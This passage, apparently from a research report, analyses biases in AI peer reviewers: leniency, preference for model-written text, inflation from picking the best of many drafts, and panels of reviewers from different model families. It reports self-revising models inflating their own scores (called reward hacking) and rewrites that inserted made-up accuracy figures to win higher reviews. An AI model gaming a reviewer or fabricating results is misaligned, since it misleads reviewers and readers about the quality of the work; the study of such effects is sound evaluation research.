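Reviews with more model involvement gave higher scores. Fully human-written reviews averaged about 4.1 and fully model-written ones about 4.4, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Emi attributes the higher scores to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The 0.3 difference is close to the 0.25 that Sharma and colleagues found for human-written papers, so leniency is enough to explain it.

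To test for a preference, Pangram would have to report the scores that model-written papers received in model-written reviews and in human ones. Emi's analysis treats papers and reviews separately, and it doesn't identify which models wrote them.

### Three reviewers at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each reviewed all 253 complete submissions on a scale from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 each went to a human expert, who didn't see the models' reviews.

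| Reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini's average score was 1.93 points higher than GPT-5's for the same papers, on a scale that spans only five points. The global health study mentioned earlier also found GPT-5 harsh and Gemini 2.5 Pro lenient. Both models would count as cross-family reviewers for a paper by Claude, so the choice between them could change its score far more than any same-family preference measured so far.

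All three reviewers had the same instructions, which the organisers had tuned on ICLR papers to make the models' scores correlate with human ones. But correlation, like a ranking, does not measure how lenient a reviewer is.

The conference averaged scores from reviewers in three model families, but this didn't remove the problem either. A paper could reach the required average of 4 with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and technically flawless, while the human expert suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that it reported only the good results.

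All three reviewers' scores would probably be closer to the human scores on ordinary papers. The human experts received these 79 papers because the models had scored them highly, so the group will include many that the models overrated.

These reviews could also provide a test of family preference. GPT models contributed to 62.5% of the 48 accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude models to 33.3% each, so reviewers from all three families scored papers from all three. The organisers have published the papers and reviews, but their analysis doesn't break down the scores by the model that wrote the paper. Mixed authorship would complicate the test, since 27% of the accepted papers credit more than one model and many had substantial human help. Human reviewers also scored only the 79 papers that the models rated highest.

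### Crossing writers with reviewers on short proposals

A complete test would have research agents from several families write papers, have reviewers from the same families score all of them, and compare their scores with human scores. Li and colleagues had only one family of writers, Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the writers, and Bianchi and colleagues didn't separate the scores by writer. The AI Scientist team compared several writer models, but with one reviewer at a time.

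*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this design, although it used one-page research proposals. For each of eight projects, a human expert, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote a proposal from the same title, background and goal. Four human reviewers, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored all 32 proposals from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote them.

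| Writer | Human reviewers | Claude as reviewer | ChatGPT as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.25 | 4.63 | 4.66 |
| Claude | 3.52 | 4.25 | 4.16 |
| DeepSeek | 3.74 | 4.53 | 4.41 |
| Human expert | 3.52 | 3.59 | 3.47 |

Claude, ChatGPT and the human reviewers gave the human-written proposals almost the same score, so neither model was lenient overall. But on average, Claude scored the model-written proposals 0.88 points above the human-written ones, and ChatGPT scored them 0.94 points above. The human reviewers saw no difference between the two groups. By the definition used here, the models' shared liking for model-written text was therefore about 0.9 points.

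Liu and colleagues concluded that reviewers don't prefer text from their own vendor, because both ChatGPT and Claude gave ChatGPT's proposals the highest scores. But ChatGPT's proposals could appeal to models in general, which would hide a smaller preference for a reviewer's own family. The scores in the table allow a better estimate. ChatGPT scored the DeepSeek and human-written proposals 0.12 points lower than Claude did but scored its own family's proposals 0.03 points higher, which suggests a preference of 0.15 points for its own family. The same calculation gives −0.03 for Claude, for an average of +0.06.

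With eight proposals per writer, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. Both also measure only family premiums, because the writers were 2025 models and the reviewers were newer. Still, the shared liking was about fifteen times larger than the average family premium. The inflation for ChatGPT's proposals was 1.41 points when ChatGPT reviewed them and 1.38 when Claude did.

Why the models preferred model-written proposals is less clear. Both gave them nearly full marks for clarity and structure, which could reflect style. But after subtracting the human reviewers' own preferences, the models favored these proposals by 0.8 to 1.0 points on choice of methods, compared with 1.1 on clarity. The effect appeared even though the reviewers used a detailed rubric for each of these criteria.

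Both models also correctly identified every proposal as human-written or model-written. To check whether asking about authorship had influenced the scores, Liu and colleagues had another OpenAI system score the proposals first and guess their origin afterwards. It still scored the model-written ones a full point higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recognised only 67% of the model-written proposals, preferred them by about half a point. The preference may be weaker in models that recognise model-written text less reliably, but results from one such model aren't enough to establish that.

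The results also depend on how much effort the human experts put in. The human reviewers preferred the expert's proposal in five of the eight projects, and the model-written proposals did best where the expert's plan was unusually thin. The two AI reviewers preferred the model-written proposals in all eight. A one-page plan contains no results, so there are no coding errors or false claims about experiments for a reviewer to overlook. Overlooking such errors might produce a family premium in a full paper even if there was none in the proposals.

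## What happens when drafts are chosen and revised by the same reviewer

In most studies so far, a reviewer scored a finished paper that was not revised afterward. A research agent can also write many drafts and keep the one its reviewer scores highest, or rewrite a draft until its score rises. Whether this selection or rewriting makes the reviewer's bias worse depends on whether the bias is the same for every draft.

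If a reviewer scored all ten of a model's drafts 0.3 points too high, the same draft would still rank first. The extra points might lift that draft over an acceptance threshold, but the bias would still be 0.3 points if the model wrote 100 drafts.

A reviewer's bias can change which draft is chosen if it varies between drafts. One draft may happen to use more phrasing that is familiar to the reviewer, or contain an error that the reviewer overlooks, which makes it more likely to get the highest score. With more drafts to choose from, the winner will tend to suit the reviewer's preferences even better.

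### Choosing the best of ten drafts

The size of this effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that each draft's score has three parts:

score = quality + taste + noise

Quality is the score an unbiased human would give. Taste is how much the reviewer likes a draft beyond its quality, compared with the writer's other drafts. Noise is the part of the reviewer's score that changes each time the reviewer reads the same draft. We assume the three parts are independent and follow bell curves, with variances of 1 for quality, 0.5 for taste and 0.5 for noise.

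The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft scores about 2.18 points more than an average draft. Each part contributes to this gain in proportion to its variance, so quality provides 1.09 points, and taste and noise provide 0.54 each.

The table shows how much better than average the winning draft would look to different readers, assuming that half of the taste variance is common to all model families.

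| Score for the winning draft, compared with an average draft | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score that selected it | +0.80 | +2.18 | +3.55 |
| A second reading by the same reviewer | +0.60 | +1.63 | +2.66 |
| A reading by a cross-family reviewer | +0.50 | +1.36 | +2.22 |
| A reading by an unbiased human | +0.40 | +1.09 | +1.77 |

With ten drafts, selection alone inflates the winning score by 1.09 points, even though the reviewer has no constant premium. A fresh reviewer from another model family would report a gain of 1.36 points instead of 2.18. But two-thirds of that correction comes from removing random scoring error that favored the winning draft, and a second reading by the original reviewer would remove it too.

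The result depends heavily on the assumption about shared taste. If all of the taste were shared, the cross-family reviewer's figure would be 1.63, the same as on the original reviewer's second reading. Żatuchin found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own, which suggests the shared part could be large. But that finding concerns average preferences and doesn't measure how much tastes vary between drafts from the same model.

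The reviewer's taste also leads to worse choices. Without it, and with the same noise, the draft chosen from ten would be 1.26 points better than average in quality, rather than 1.09. Averaging five readings by the same reviewer, much as The AI Scientist does, raises the quality gain from 1.09 to 1.22 if the noise in the readings is independent, but it also raises the taste gain from 0.54 to 0.61.

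The problem gets worse when the drafts are similar in quality. The AI Scientist-v2 produced 24 write-ups of one idea, and drafts like these may differ more in presentation than in scientific merit. If the variance of quality were 0.25 instead of 1, the draft chosen from ten would gain only 0.34 points in quality but 0.69 in taste.

### Models that mark and revise their own translations

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of inflation in models that are now several generations old. In their main experiment, six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. For ten rounds, each model listed the errors in its translation, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if it gave that version a higher score.

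Each minor error lowered a translation's score by 1 point and each major error by 5, so scores ran from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. For three of the models, a graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from before any revision and 50 from after the tenth round.

| Model | Own score before | Own score after | Human score before | Human score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 | −0.52 | −15.0 | −15.1 |
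| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 | −0.03 | −22.2 | −21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 | −0.72 | −17.3 | −18.3 |

All three models discarded any revision that didn't raise their own score, so they unsurprisingly ended up rating their translations as almost perfect. The human scores either fell or barely changed, so the translations hadn't improved.

One Yoruba sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated it as saying that rats had developed diabetes, and scored its own translation −11. After two revisions, the translation still had the medical history wrong, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both times.

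Xu and colleagues use "self-bias" for the gap between a model's score and the true score, which this report calls inflation. Because no other model scored the same translations, the experiment can't separate an own-model premium from leniency. GPT-4's initial gap of about 8 points could be entirely leniency. Constant leniency wouldn't explain why the gap grew to 14.6 points, but selecting drafts for the reviewer's taste and for noise in its scores would.

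The team also tested selection without revision. Three open-weight models each wrote between 1 and 32 translations of a sentence and chose their own favourite. In this test, the team estimated true quality with BLEURT, a program that compares a translation with a correct reference. For Llama 2 7B, the gap between its own score and this estimate grew from 8.75 points with one translation to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. DeepSeek's gap grew from 14.8 to 18.5, and Mixtral's from 12.4 to 18.5. The growth matches the pattern in the invented example, although these figures don't show how much came from taste and how much from noise. Training a model on its chosen translations could build these preferences into the next version.

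Some of the preference seems to be about style. When GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrased translations from a separate system, all three rated the paraphrases more generously than the originals, relative to BLEURT's estimate of quality. Xu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a loss of accuracy that the models rated as an improvement. According to another automatic measure, repeated self-revision also made translations more fluent and easier to understand, but not more accurate.

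### What outside feedback changed

Xu and colleagues then replaced the models' own feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a separate model trained to find translation errors. The feedback gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. Over five rounds, the translations by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini improved steadily on BLEURT. In the example with the mice, the human score rose from −11 to −1 after two revisions.

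These models could therefore correct mistakes once they had accurate feedback. But InstructScore, which gave that feedback, could see the correct translation, and a reviewer of a new research paper has no such answer key. Without one, a reviewer from a different model family might miss the same errors as the writer. Xu and colleagues leave open whether models also favour text from other models in their family, so their results don't show whether changing the reviewer's family would help.

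A reviewer's access to earlier drafts can matter too. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both edit and score 23 college application essays over five rounds. Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Three human annotators scored each version using the same criteria as the model, and none saw more than one version from the same sequence of revisions.

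When GPT-3.5 judged each essay along with its earlier drafts and feedback, its scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Its scores stayed close to the human ones when it judged the same essays without that history. The inflation was also no longer statistically significant when the writer and the judge were given different numbers of earlier rounds. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays were rising by the end.

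In this experiment, the shared conversation history seems to have caused more of the inflation than any lasting preference for the essays. If GPT-3.5 had simply preferred its own style, it should still have overrated the essays when it read them without that history. Starting a new conversation for each review is therefore an easy precaution, but it may not be enough. The models in Xu and colleagues' study saw only the latest translation or feedback, and their scores still became more inflated.

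### Revising whole papers

Some research agents now use reviews during the research. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes one that leaves its automated reviewer off while exploring a dataset and turns it on to test specific hypotheses. The system writes new instructions for the reviewer at the start of each project and saves them so people can check them later.

*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) studied the simpler case of editing a finished paper to get a better review. In each of ten rounds, Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 submissions to computational linguistics conferences, proposed edits and checked whether each edit followed the rules. In some versions of the study, the rules allowed only changes that needed no new experiments, such as clarifying the text, while another version let the model invent results.

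The overall score rose for 36% of the papers. Hatzel and colleagues describe the method as effective only in specific scenarios, and can't confirm that human reviewers would agree with the higher scores. Qwen's scores also matched human scores poorly before any editing. Averaged over five prompts, they were 0.74 points from the human average on a five-point scale, while giving every paper 2.5 would have been off by only 0.68.

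*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allowed much more substantial revision. A research agent revised 25 rejected and five borderline-accepted ICLR papers with public code. It could edit the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text, but had to keep each paper's central contribution. In the main experiment, the original human reviews guided the first revision, and an automated reviewer guided the next four. The reviewer searched a database of about a million papers but saw only the current draft, not earlier drafts or scores. The agent kept the full history and could see its latest score.

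The automated reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each, a gain of 1.16. To check whether the gain was specific to this reviewer, the team also used Stanford Reviewer, a separate system whose feedback the agent never saw. Its average rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a gain of 0.65.

Vats and colleagues conclude that the revisions brought "genuine gains in paper quality" and did more than please one reviewer. This is plausible, because the agent did new scientific work. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in areas such as experiments, evidence and presentation, but only 2 of 18 concerning the novelty or significance of the idea. If the agent had only learned to write the way the reviewer liked, the objections about novelty might have disappeared too. Li and colleagues also conclude that revision improved papers, after people checked 22 revised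 model-written papers against the original complaints.

In another test, the agent received no outside reviews, only the same instruction each round to criticise its own work. Its papers improved much less than with the reviewer's advice. But only the guiding reviewer scored those papers, and it might prefer papers that had followed its own advice. Scores from Stanford Reviewer for the same papers would show whether the guiding reviewer's advice was better than self-criticism.

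### How much of the gain comes from picking the best round

The gain of 1.16 compares one score for each original paper with the highest of five scores for its revisions. Even if the revisions changed nothing, the highest of five noisy scores would usually beat a single score. Vats and colleagues give the individual scores for ten randomly chosen papers, which allow a rough check. These are the averages for those ten papers:

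| Version | Guiding reviewer's average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

The final revisions scored 0.5 points higher than the originals, while the best revisions scored 1.3 points higher. Choosing the best round therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent gain in this sample. Some of those rounds may really have produced better papers, but scores also varied widely from round to round. One paper's score went from 5 to 4, 3, 6, 7 and then 6.

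Stanford Reviewer's gain of 0.65 is harder to interpret, because Vats and colleagues say only that they used the "same best-revision aggregation". If they took the version that Stanford Reviewer scored highest, the gain has the same problem. If they took the version that the guiding reviewer scored highest, Stanford Reviewer had no part in the choice, and its gain may be smaller partly because it didn't repeat the chance errors that raised the guiding reviewer's score.

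The two reviewers also use different scales. Jiang and Ng explain in *Tech Overview* that Stanford Reviewer rates a paper on seven qualities, such as originality and clarity, and combines the ratings with a formula fitted to human scores for 150 ICLR submissions. A formula like this tends to give scores less spread out than the human scores it predicts. Stanford Reviewer gave six of the ten original papers exactly 5.2, while the guiding reviewer's scores for those six ranged from 4 to 7.

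The two gains are easier to compare when each is divided by the standard deviation of that reviewer's scores for the ten original papers. The guiding reviewer's gain is then about 1.2 standard deviations and Stanford Reviewer's about 1.0. Ten papers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but the difference in how widely the two reviewers' scores vary could explain most of the gap between the raw gains of 1.16 and 0.65.

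Attributing that gap to model families would also be a mistake, because the research agent could share a family with either reviewer, both or neither. Vats and colleagues tested their reviewer's accuracy with DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7, but they don't name the model behind the agent. Jiang and Ng don't name the model behind Stanford Reviewer.

Even before revision, the guiding reviewer gave the ten papers an average score of 5.3, compared with 3.9 from the conference's human reviewers. Part of this difference may be because rejected papers include some that got unusually harsh human reviews. Still, a 6 from this reviewer doesn't mean a person would give the paper a 6, and no human reviewers scored the revised papers.

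## Reviewers from other model families

A developer worried about self-preference can give the review to a model from another family. That reviewer adds no own-model or family premium to the writer's score. It may also catch mistakes that only the writer's family tends to make, like the data leakage that model A kept missing in the earlier example.

A reviewer from another model family can't remove the leniency or the preference for model-written text that model reviewers share, and this shared bias looks large. GPT-4o and Gemini preferred DeepSeek's papers about as much as DeepSeek-R1 did, and in the study of research proposals the shared preference was about fifteen times the average family premium. The new reviewer might also be worse at finding mistakes.

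### Papers rewritten to raise their scores

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested GPT and Claude reviewers on papers that GPT models had rewritten. They gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 the source text of 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions, together with an AI review of each paper, and told them to rewrite the paper so that it would score higher. The rewriters couldn't run any new experiments. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet then scored the papers before and after. (The main text gives the Claude version as 4.6, while the appendix lists 4.5.)

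Across the 24 combinations of two rewriters, three reviewers and four versions of the prompt, the average score rose by 0.45 on the ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Each rewrite was a single attempt costing about 25 cents, so none of this gain comes from picking the best of several rounds.

For all three reviewers, scores went up much more often than they went down. Since Claude also gave higher scores to papers that a GPT model had rewritten, a developer who switched to Claude would still have a reviewer that rewriting can influence.

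The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This is consistent with self-preference, as Baumann and colleagues say, but the experiment had no Claude rewriter, so the GPT reviewers may simply react more strongly to any rewriting. Because all the rewritten text came from one family, the additive model can't separate the family term from differences between the judges. Papers rewritten by Claude would help separate them. If family preference is the cause, Claude's scores should rise more for those papers than the GPT reviewers' scores do.

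GPT-5.4's rewrites produced the biggest increases with every reviewer, including GPT-5.1, which therefore gave GPT-5.4's rewrites a larger increase than its own. This is evidence against a large preference for a reviewer's own model. GPT-5.1 may still have a small preference for its own text that GPT-5.4's greater skill outweighed.

Baumann and colleagues call the rewriting "paper laundering" and regard it as mostly cosmetic. The word counts support this. On average, the rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", than they removed, and 45% more emphatic words, such as "robust". But the prompt also included an instruction to fix every weakness in the review, and some rewrites went well beyond style. The team inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. One now had an ablation with made-up accuracy figures, and another had a new theorem without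 a proof.

The 0.45 is therefore a mixture of effects, none of which reflects new scientific work. Reviewers may have liked the new style, given credit for apparent answers to the complaints, and believed invented results.

### What GPT and Claude reviewers have in common

Before any rewriting, GPT-5.1 gave these papers an average score of 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave them 6.1, while human reviewers gave them 4.3. Both models scored the papers higher than the human reviewers did, even though their prompt called for "incredibly high standards".

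Replacing GPT-5.1 with Claude as the reviewer would cut the gap with human reviewers from 3.0 points to 1.8. This is a useful improvement, but it probably comes from Claude being less lenient and has little to do with model family, since people submitted these papers to an ordinary conference. The remaining 1.8 points are leniency that both models show.

The two models also agreed with each other about which papers were better, much more than either agreed with people:

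| Pair of reviewers | Correlation between their scores |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Claude | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human reviewer | 0.26 |
| Claude and a human reviewer | 0.12 |
| Either model and a human reviewer | 0.15 |
| Two human reviewers | 0.14 |

It is tempting to read the 0.49 as proof of a shared bias, but two excellent reviewers would also agree, because both would see which papers were good. Human scores allow a rough separation of the two explanations. Suppose that a paper's quality is the only thing that makes a model agree with a person, or one person with another. Quality alone would then produce a correlation between the two models of

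0.260 × 0.119 / 0.137 ≈ 0.23

The other 0.27 would come from tastes or mistakes that the models share with each other but not with people. On the same assumptions, the errors in the two models' scores correlate at about 0.4. With only 60 papers, this figure is very rough, and Claude's correlation with human reviewers isn't clearly above zero. Still, it suggests that about half of the agreement between GPT and Claude comes from tastes or mistakes that people don't share.

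Their written comments overlap too. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into numbers representing its meaning and wording, then scored the similarity between reviews, with 1 meaning identical. When they compared only the weaknesses and questions, the GPT and Claude reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.835, compared with 0.658 for human reviews. Both models had the same prompt and required format, which must account for some of this. But a second reviewer is mainly useful for noticing what the first one missed, and these two often noticed similar things.

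Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, found a more specific habit that GPT and Claude reviewers share. They asked two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) to review 800 papers from four recent conferences, all with appendices of at least 15 pages. The prompt was two sentences long, like one a busy referee might type. Each model then named the section of the paper that each criticism in its review came from.

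In almost every combination of model and conference, about half or more of the model's criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix. The average across the four models was 62.0% for ICLR 2027 papers, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024. Human reviewers often criticised the opening pages, where a paper explains its problem and why it matters, but the models rarely did. A developer who paired a GPT reviewer with a Claude reviewer would therefore get two reviews that examine the appendix closely, and perhaps neither would question the paper's basic idea.

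GPT-5, an older model, took less than 30% of its criticisms from appendix material, so in this respect GPT-6 Astra reviews more like Claude Opus 5.5 than like its predecessor. Relying on appendix material therefore doesn't seem specific to either family, and models from different companies can evidently become more alike as they improve.

The comparison with people is less exact because the human reviews cover different papers from earlier years, when appendices were often shorter, and because a model decided which section each human criticism referred to. Ghosh and colleagues also didn't measure scores or check whether the criticisms were right, and a reviewer that finds a real error on page 25 is doing something useful. The study does show that two families can share a habit that neither would correct in the other.

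### How much a panel can average out

A developer can average the scores of several outside reviewers instead of choosing one. *Replacing judges with juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed this method, with a panel of diverse models as the judges. The hope is that the judges will make different errors, which will partly cancel.

How well this works depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If each of n judges has an error variance of s², and each pair of judges' errors has a correlation of r, then

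variance of the average = (s² / n) × (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If three judges' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging their scores reduces the error variance to a third of a single judge's variance, s². If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance falls only to two-thirds of s², because half of each judge's error variance is shared. Averaging cuts the unshared half to a third but does not reduce the shared half, which leaves 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67 of s².

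| Number of judges | Error variance left if errors are independent | Error variance left if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% |

The formula covers only errors that vary from paper to paper. Averaging doesn't reduce a constant bias that all the judges share. If three judges each score 1.5 points too high, their average is also 1.5 points too high, and adding more judges with the same bias doesn't change that.

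A panel can dilute a family premium, though. If one of three judges comes from the writer's family and adds 0.3 points to that family's papers, the panel's average rises by 0.1. Dropping that judge would remove the 0.1, but two judges average out less error than three. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the error variance of the panel's average would rise from 67% to 75% of a single judge's. When the premium is small, the added error could easily outweigh the bias removed.

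Baumann and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue against automated peer review. They say human reviewers are biased and inconsistent in different ways, so their errors partly cancel, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make similar errors. They also found that averaged human scores predicted ICLR 2026 decisions better than averaged AI scores did. Among 1,850 papers with at least two human and two AI reviews, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 80% of the time, and a higher average AI score about 75% of the time. This result supports their argument less than it seems to, because the people making the decisions had read these reviews and may have paid less attention to the ones that seemed to come from a model.

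### Three families of judges marking reviews

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is the most direct recent test of whether judges on a panel favour their own family. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and asked twelve automated reviewers to review the copies. Some errors were as small as a wrong second decimal, and others as blatant as percentages adding up to more than 100.

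A panel of three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then decided whether each review had found each error. Eight of the twelve reviewers ran on a single model from one of the judges' families, so the team could compare the related judge with the other two on the same reviews. A judge that favoured its family would credit related reviewers with more detections than the other two judges did.

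After adjustment for each judge's overall leniency, the related judge credited 1.3 percentage points fewer detections on the astrophysics papers (95% interval −2.4 to −0.3) and about the same number on the machine-learning papers (a difference of −0.05 points, 95% interval −0.7 to +0.7). Any favouritism on average must therefore have been tiny.

The cases where the judges disagreed also show no sign that judges favoured reviewers from their own model family. When only one judge thought that a review had found the error, that judge was from the reviewer's family in 17% of cases for astrophysics and 24% for machine learning. If judges favoured their own family, these shares should have been more than a third.

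This is a careful test, but the judges were marking reviews, not papers, and they had a description of each planted error to look for. That left little room for taste, and the three judges' verdicts correlated at 0.90 or more. The audit also included a vaguer task, in which three judges decided whether complaints about the unaltered papers were justified, and there the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. Scoring a paper is much more like the second task, but Zubeldia and colleagues tested for family preference only on the first.

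The team points out that the comparison also can't detect a preference that all three judges share. A small human check found a possible sign of one. One of the researchers, who didn't know the panel's verdicts, marked the reviews of one paper and agreed with the panel on 127 of 132 decisions. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a detection that the researcher rejected. Five cases marked by one person are weak evidence, but if the pattern is real, the judges share a leniency that a panel can't average out.

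### Hiding who wrote the paper

A developer could also keep the same reviewer but have a third model paraphrase every paper before review, so that the wording no longer resembles the writer's. In *Beyond the Surface*, which tested this idea on short answers, putting both candidates into the same style removed a third to a half of the measured self-preference.

Whole papers are harder to disguise by paraphrasing, because the paraphrasing model has a style of its own. After GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote the papers in the rewriting experiment, the abstracts and introductions were more alike, and their average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529. A disguise should have roughly that effect, but the papers also moved towards a style that all three reviewers scored more highly. Baumann and colleagues had asked the models to rewrite for higher scores, so a paraphraser with neutral instructions might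 inflate scores less. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's scores rose in LLM-REVAL when a model only polished the prose.

If a developer paraphrases every paper with the same model, comparisons between papers may become fairer, but all the scores would rise and be less useful for deciding whether a paper meets a fixed standard. A paraphraser can also change the content, as the invented ablation shows, so someone would have to check each version against the original.

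Paraphrasing also won't help a reviewer notice the mistakes that it shares with the writer.

### When the outside reviewer is worse

Switching families can do more harm than good if the new reviewer finds fewer mistakes. The audit shows how widely current models differ in their ability to find them. In one setup, the reviewers got only a one-sentence request for a referee report, and in another they got several thousand words of instructions on what to check and how.

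| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Suppose a research agent runs on GPT-5.5, and its developer replaces the GPT-5.5 reviewer with Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the review more independent. With the short prompt, the share of planted errors caught in machine-learning papers would fall from 64% to 11%. No family premium measured so far seems large enough to justify that loss.

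However, the comparison could be unfair to the outside reviewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the errors, so the table doesn't show how well GPT-5.5 would spot its own mistakes, and it may be worse at that. With the long prompt on machine-learning papers, Claude would become a better choice than GPT-5.5 if GPT-5.5's detection rate fell by more than 9 points on its own mistakes. For Gemini to become the better choice, the rate would have to fall by 30 points.

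A 9-point fall is quite believable. Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong maths answers 20 points more often than for another model's. The task was different and the model older, but the result shows a blind spot of this size is possible. Replacing a strong reviewer with a slightly weaker one from another family is therefore a reasonable gamble, but replacing it with a much weaker one probably isn't.

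A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping the first reviewer alongside the new one and collecting every error that either finds, although the extra reviewer will also raise some false alarms. On the astrophysics papers with the long prompt, GPT-5.5 missed 39% of the errors and Claude missed 47%. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would miss only 18%.

Reviewers tend to miss some of the same errors, though. Across pairs of systems in the audit, the correlation between the errors they found ranged from about 0.2 to 0.54. Correlations in that range would lower the combined figure to between 69% and 77%, which is still clearly better than the 61% that GPT-5.5 found alone. This estimate is rough because several of the systems in those pairs combined models from more than one family.

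A single model with a detailed prompt can find about as many errors as a reviewer that combines model families. Zubeldia and colleagues also built a reviewer, SKEPTHICAL, which combines GPT, Claude and Gemini models with tools that run calculations, check algebra and retrieve cited papers. It found 70.6% of the planted errors in astrophysics and 76.7% in machine learning. GPT-5.5 alone, with a 471-word prompt listing what to look for, found 68.9% and 76.1%, and neither difference was significant.

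SKEPTHICAL raised far fewer false alarms. On the unaltered papers, the team judged 3% to 4% of its complaints to be clearly wrong, compared with 17% to 21% for GPT-5.5 with that prompt. In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL also caught 47% of the planted citation errors (false claims about other papers), while GPT-5.5 caught 29%. This is probably because SKEPTHICAL had to open each cited paper it checked, while GPT-5.5 relied on memory. A second model from another family that also relied on memory might be just as inaccurate.

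## Reviewers checked against human judgment

Model reviewers from different families share a tendency to be lenient and a bias toward model-written text. Switching to another family doesn't remove these biases, but human scores can help correct them. A human anchor is a set of human scores that a developer uses to train, correct or check an automated reviewer.

Developers can train the reviewer on human reviews so that it learns to score as people do. They can have people score a sample of papers and use those scores to correct the reviewer's average score. Or they can treat the automated review as advice and let people decide. Training needs the least new human work, because conferences such as ICLR already publish thousands of reviews.

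### Training on human reviews

Idahl and Ahmadi (2024) built OpenReviewer by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on about 79,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews whose writers had reported high confidence. They then compared it with ordinary models on 400 papers it hadn't seen.

| Reviewer | Average score out of 10 | Average distance from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.4 | |
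| OpenReviewer | 5.4 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without the training | 8.1 | 2.95 |
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 2.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.6 | 2.77 |

Training removed all 2.7 points of Llama's leniency, but it may not have taught the model to tell good papers from bad ones. The human scores had a standard deviation of 1.2, so if they follow a bell curve, a reviewer that gave every paper 5.4 would also be off by about 0.96 on average. Idahl and Ahmadi did not measure how well OpenReviewer ranks papers.

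Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CycleResearcher*, trained Mistral Large 2 on the reviews of 4,189 ICLR papers. The resulting reviewer, CycleReviewer, simulates several referees, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores. The team set aside one human review of each paper and used the average of the others as the true score. CycleReviewer was off by 0.92 points on average and the human reviewer by 1.16. The paper claims a 27% improvement, but these figures give 21%. The comparison favours CycleReviewer because a single person's score is more likely to be extreme than an average of several.

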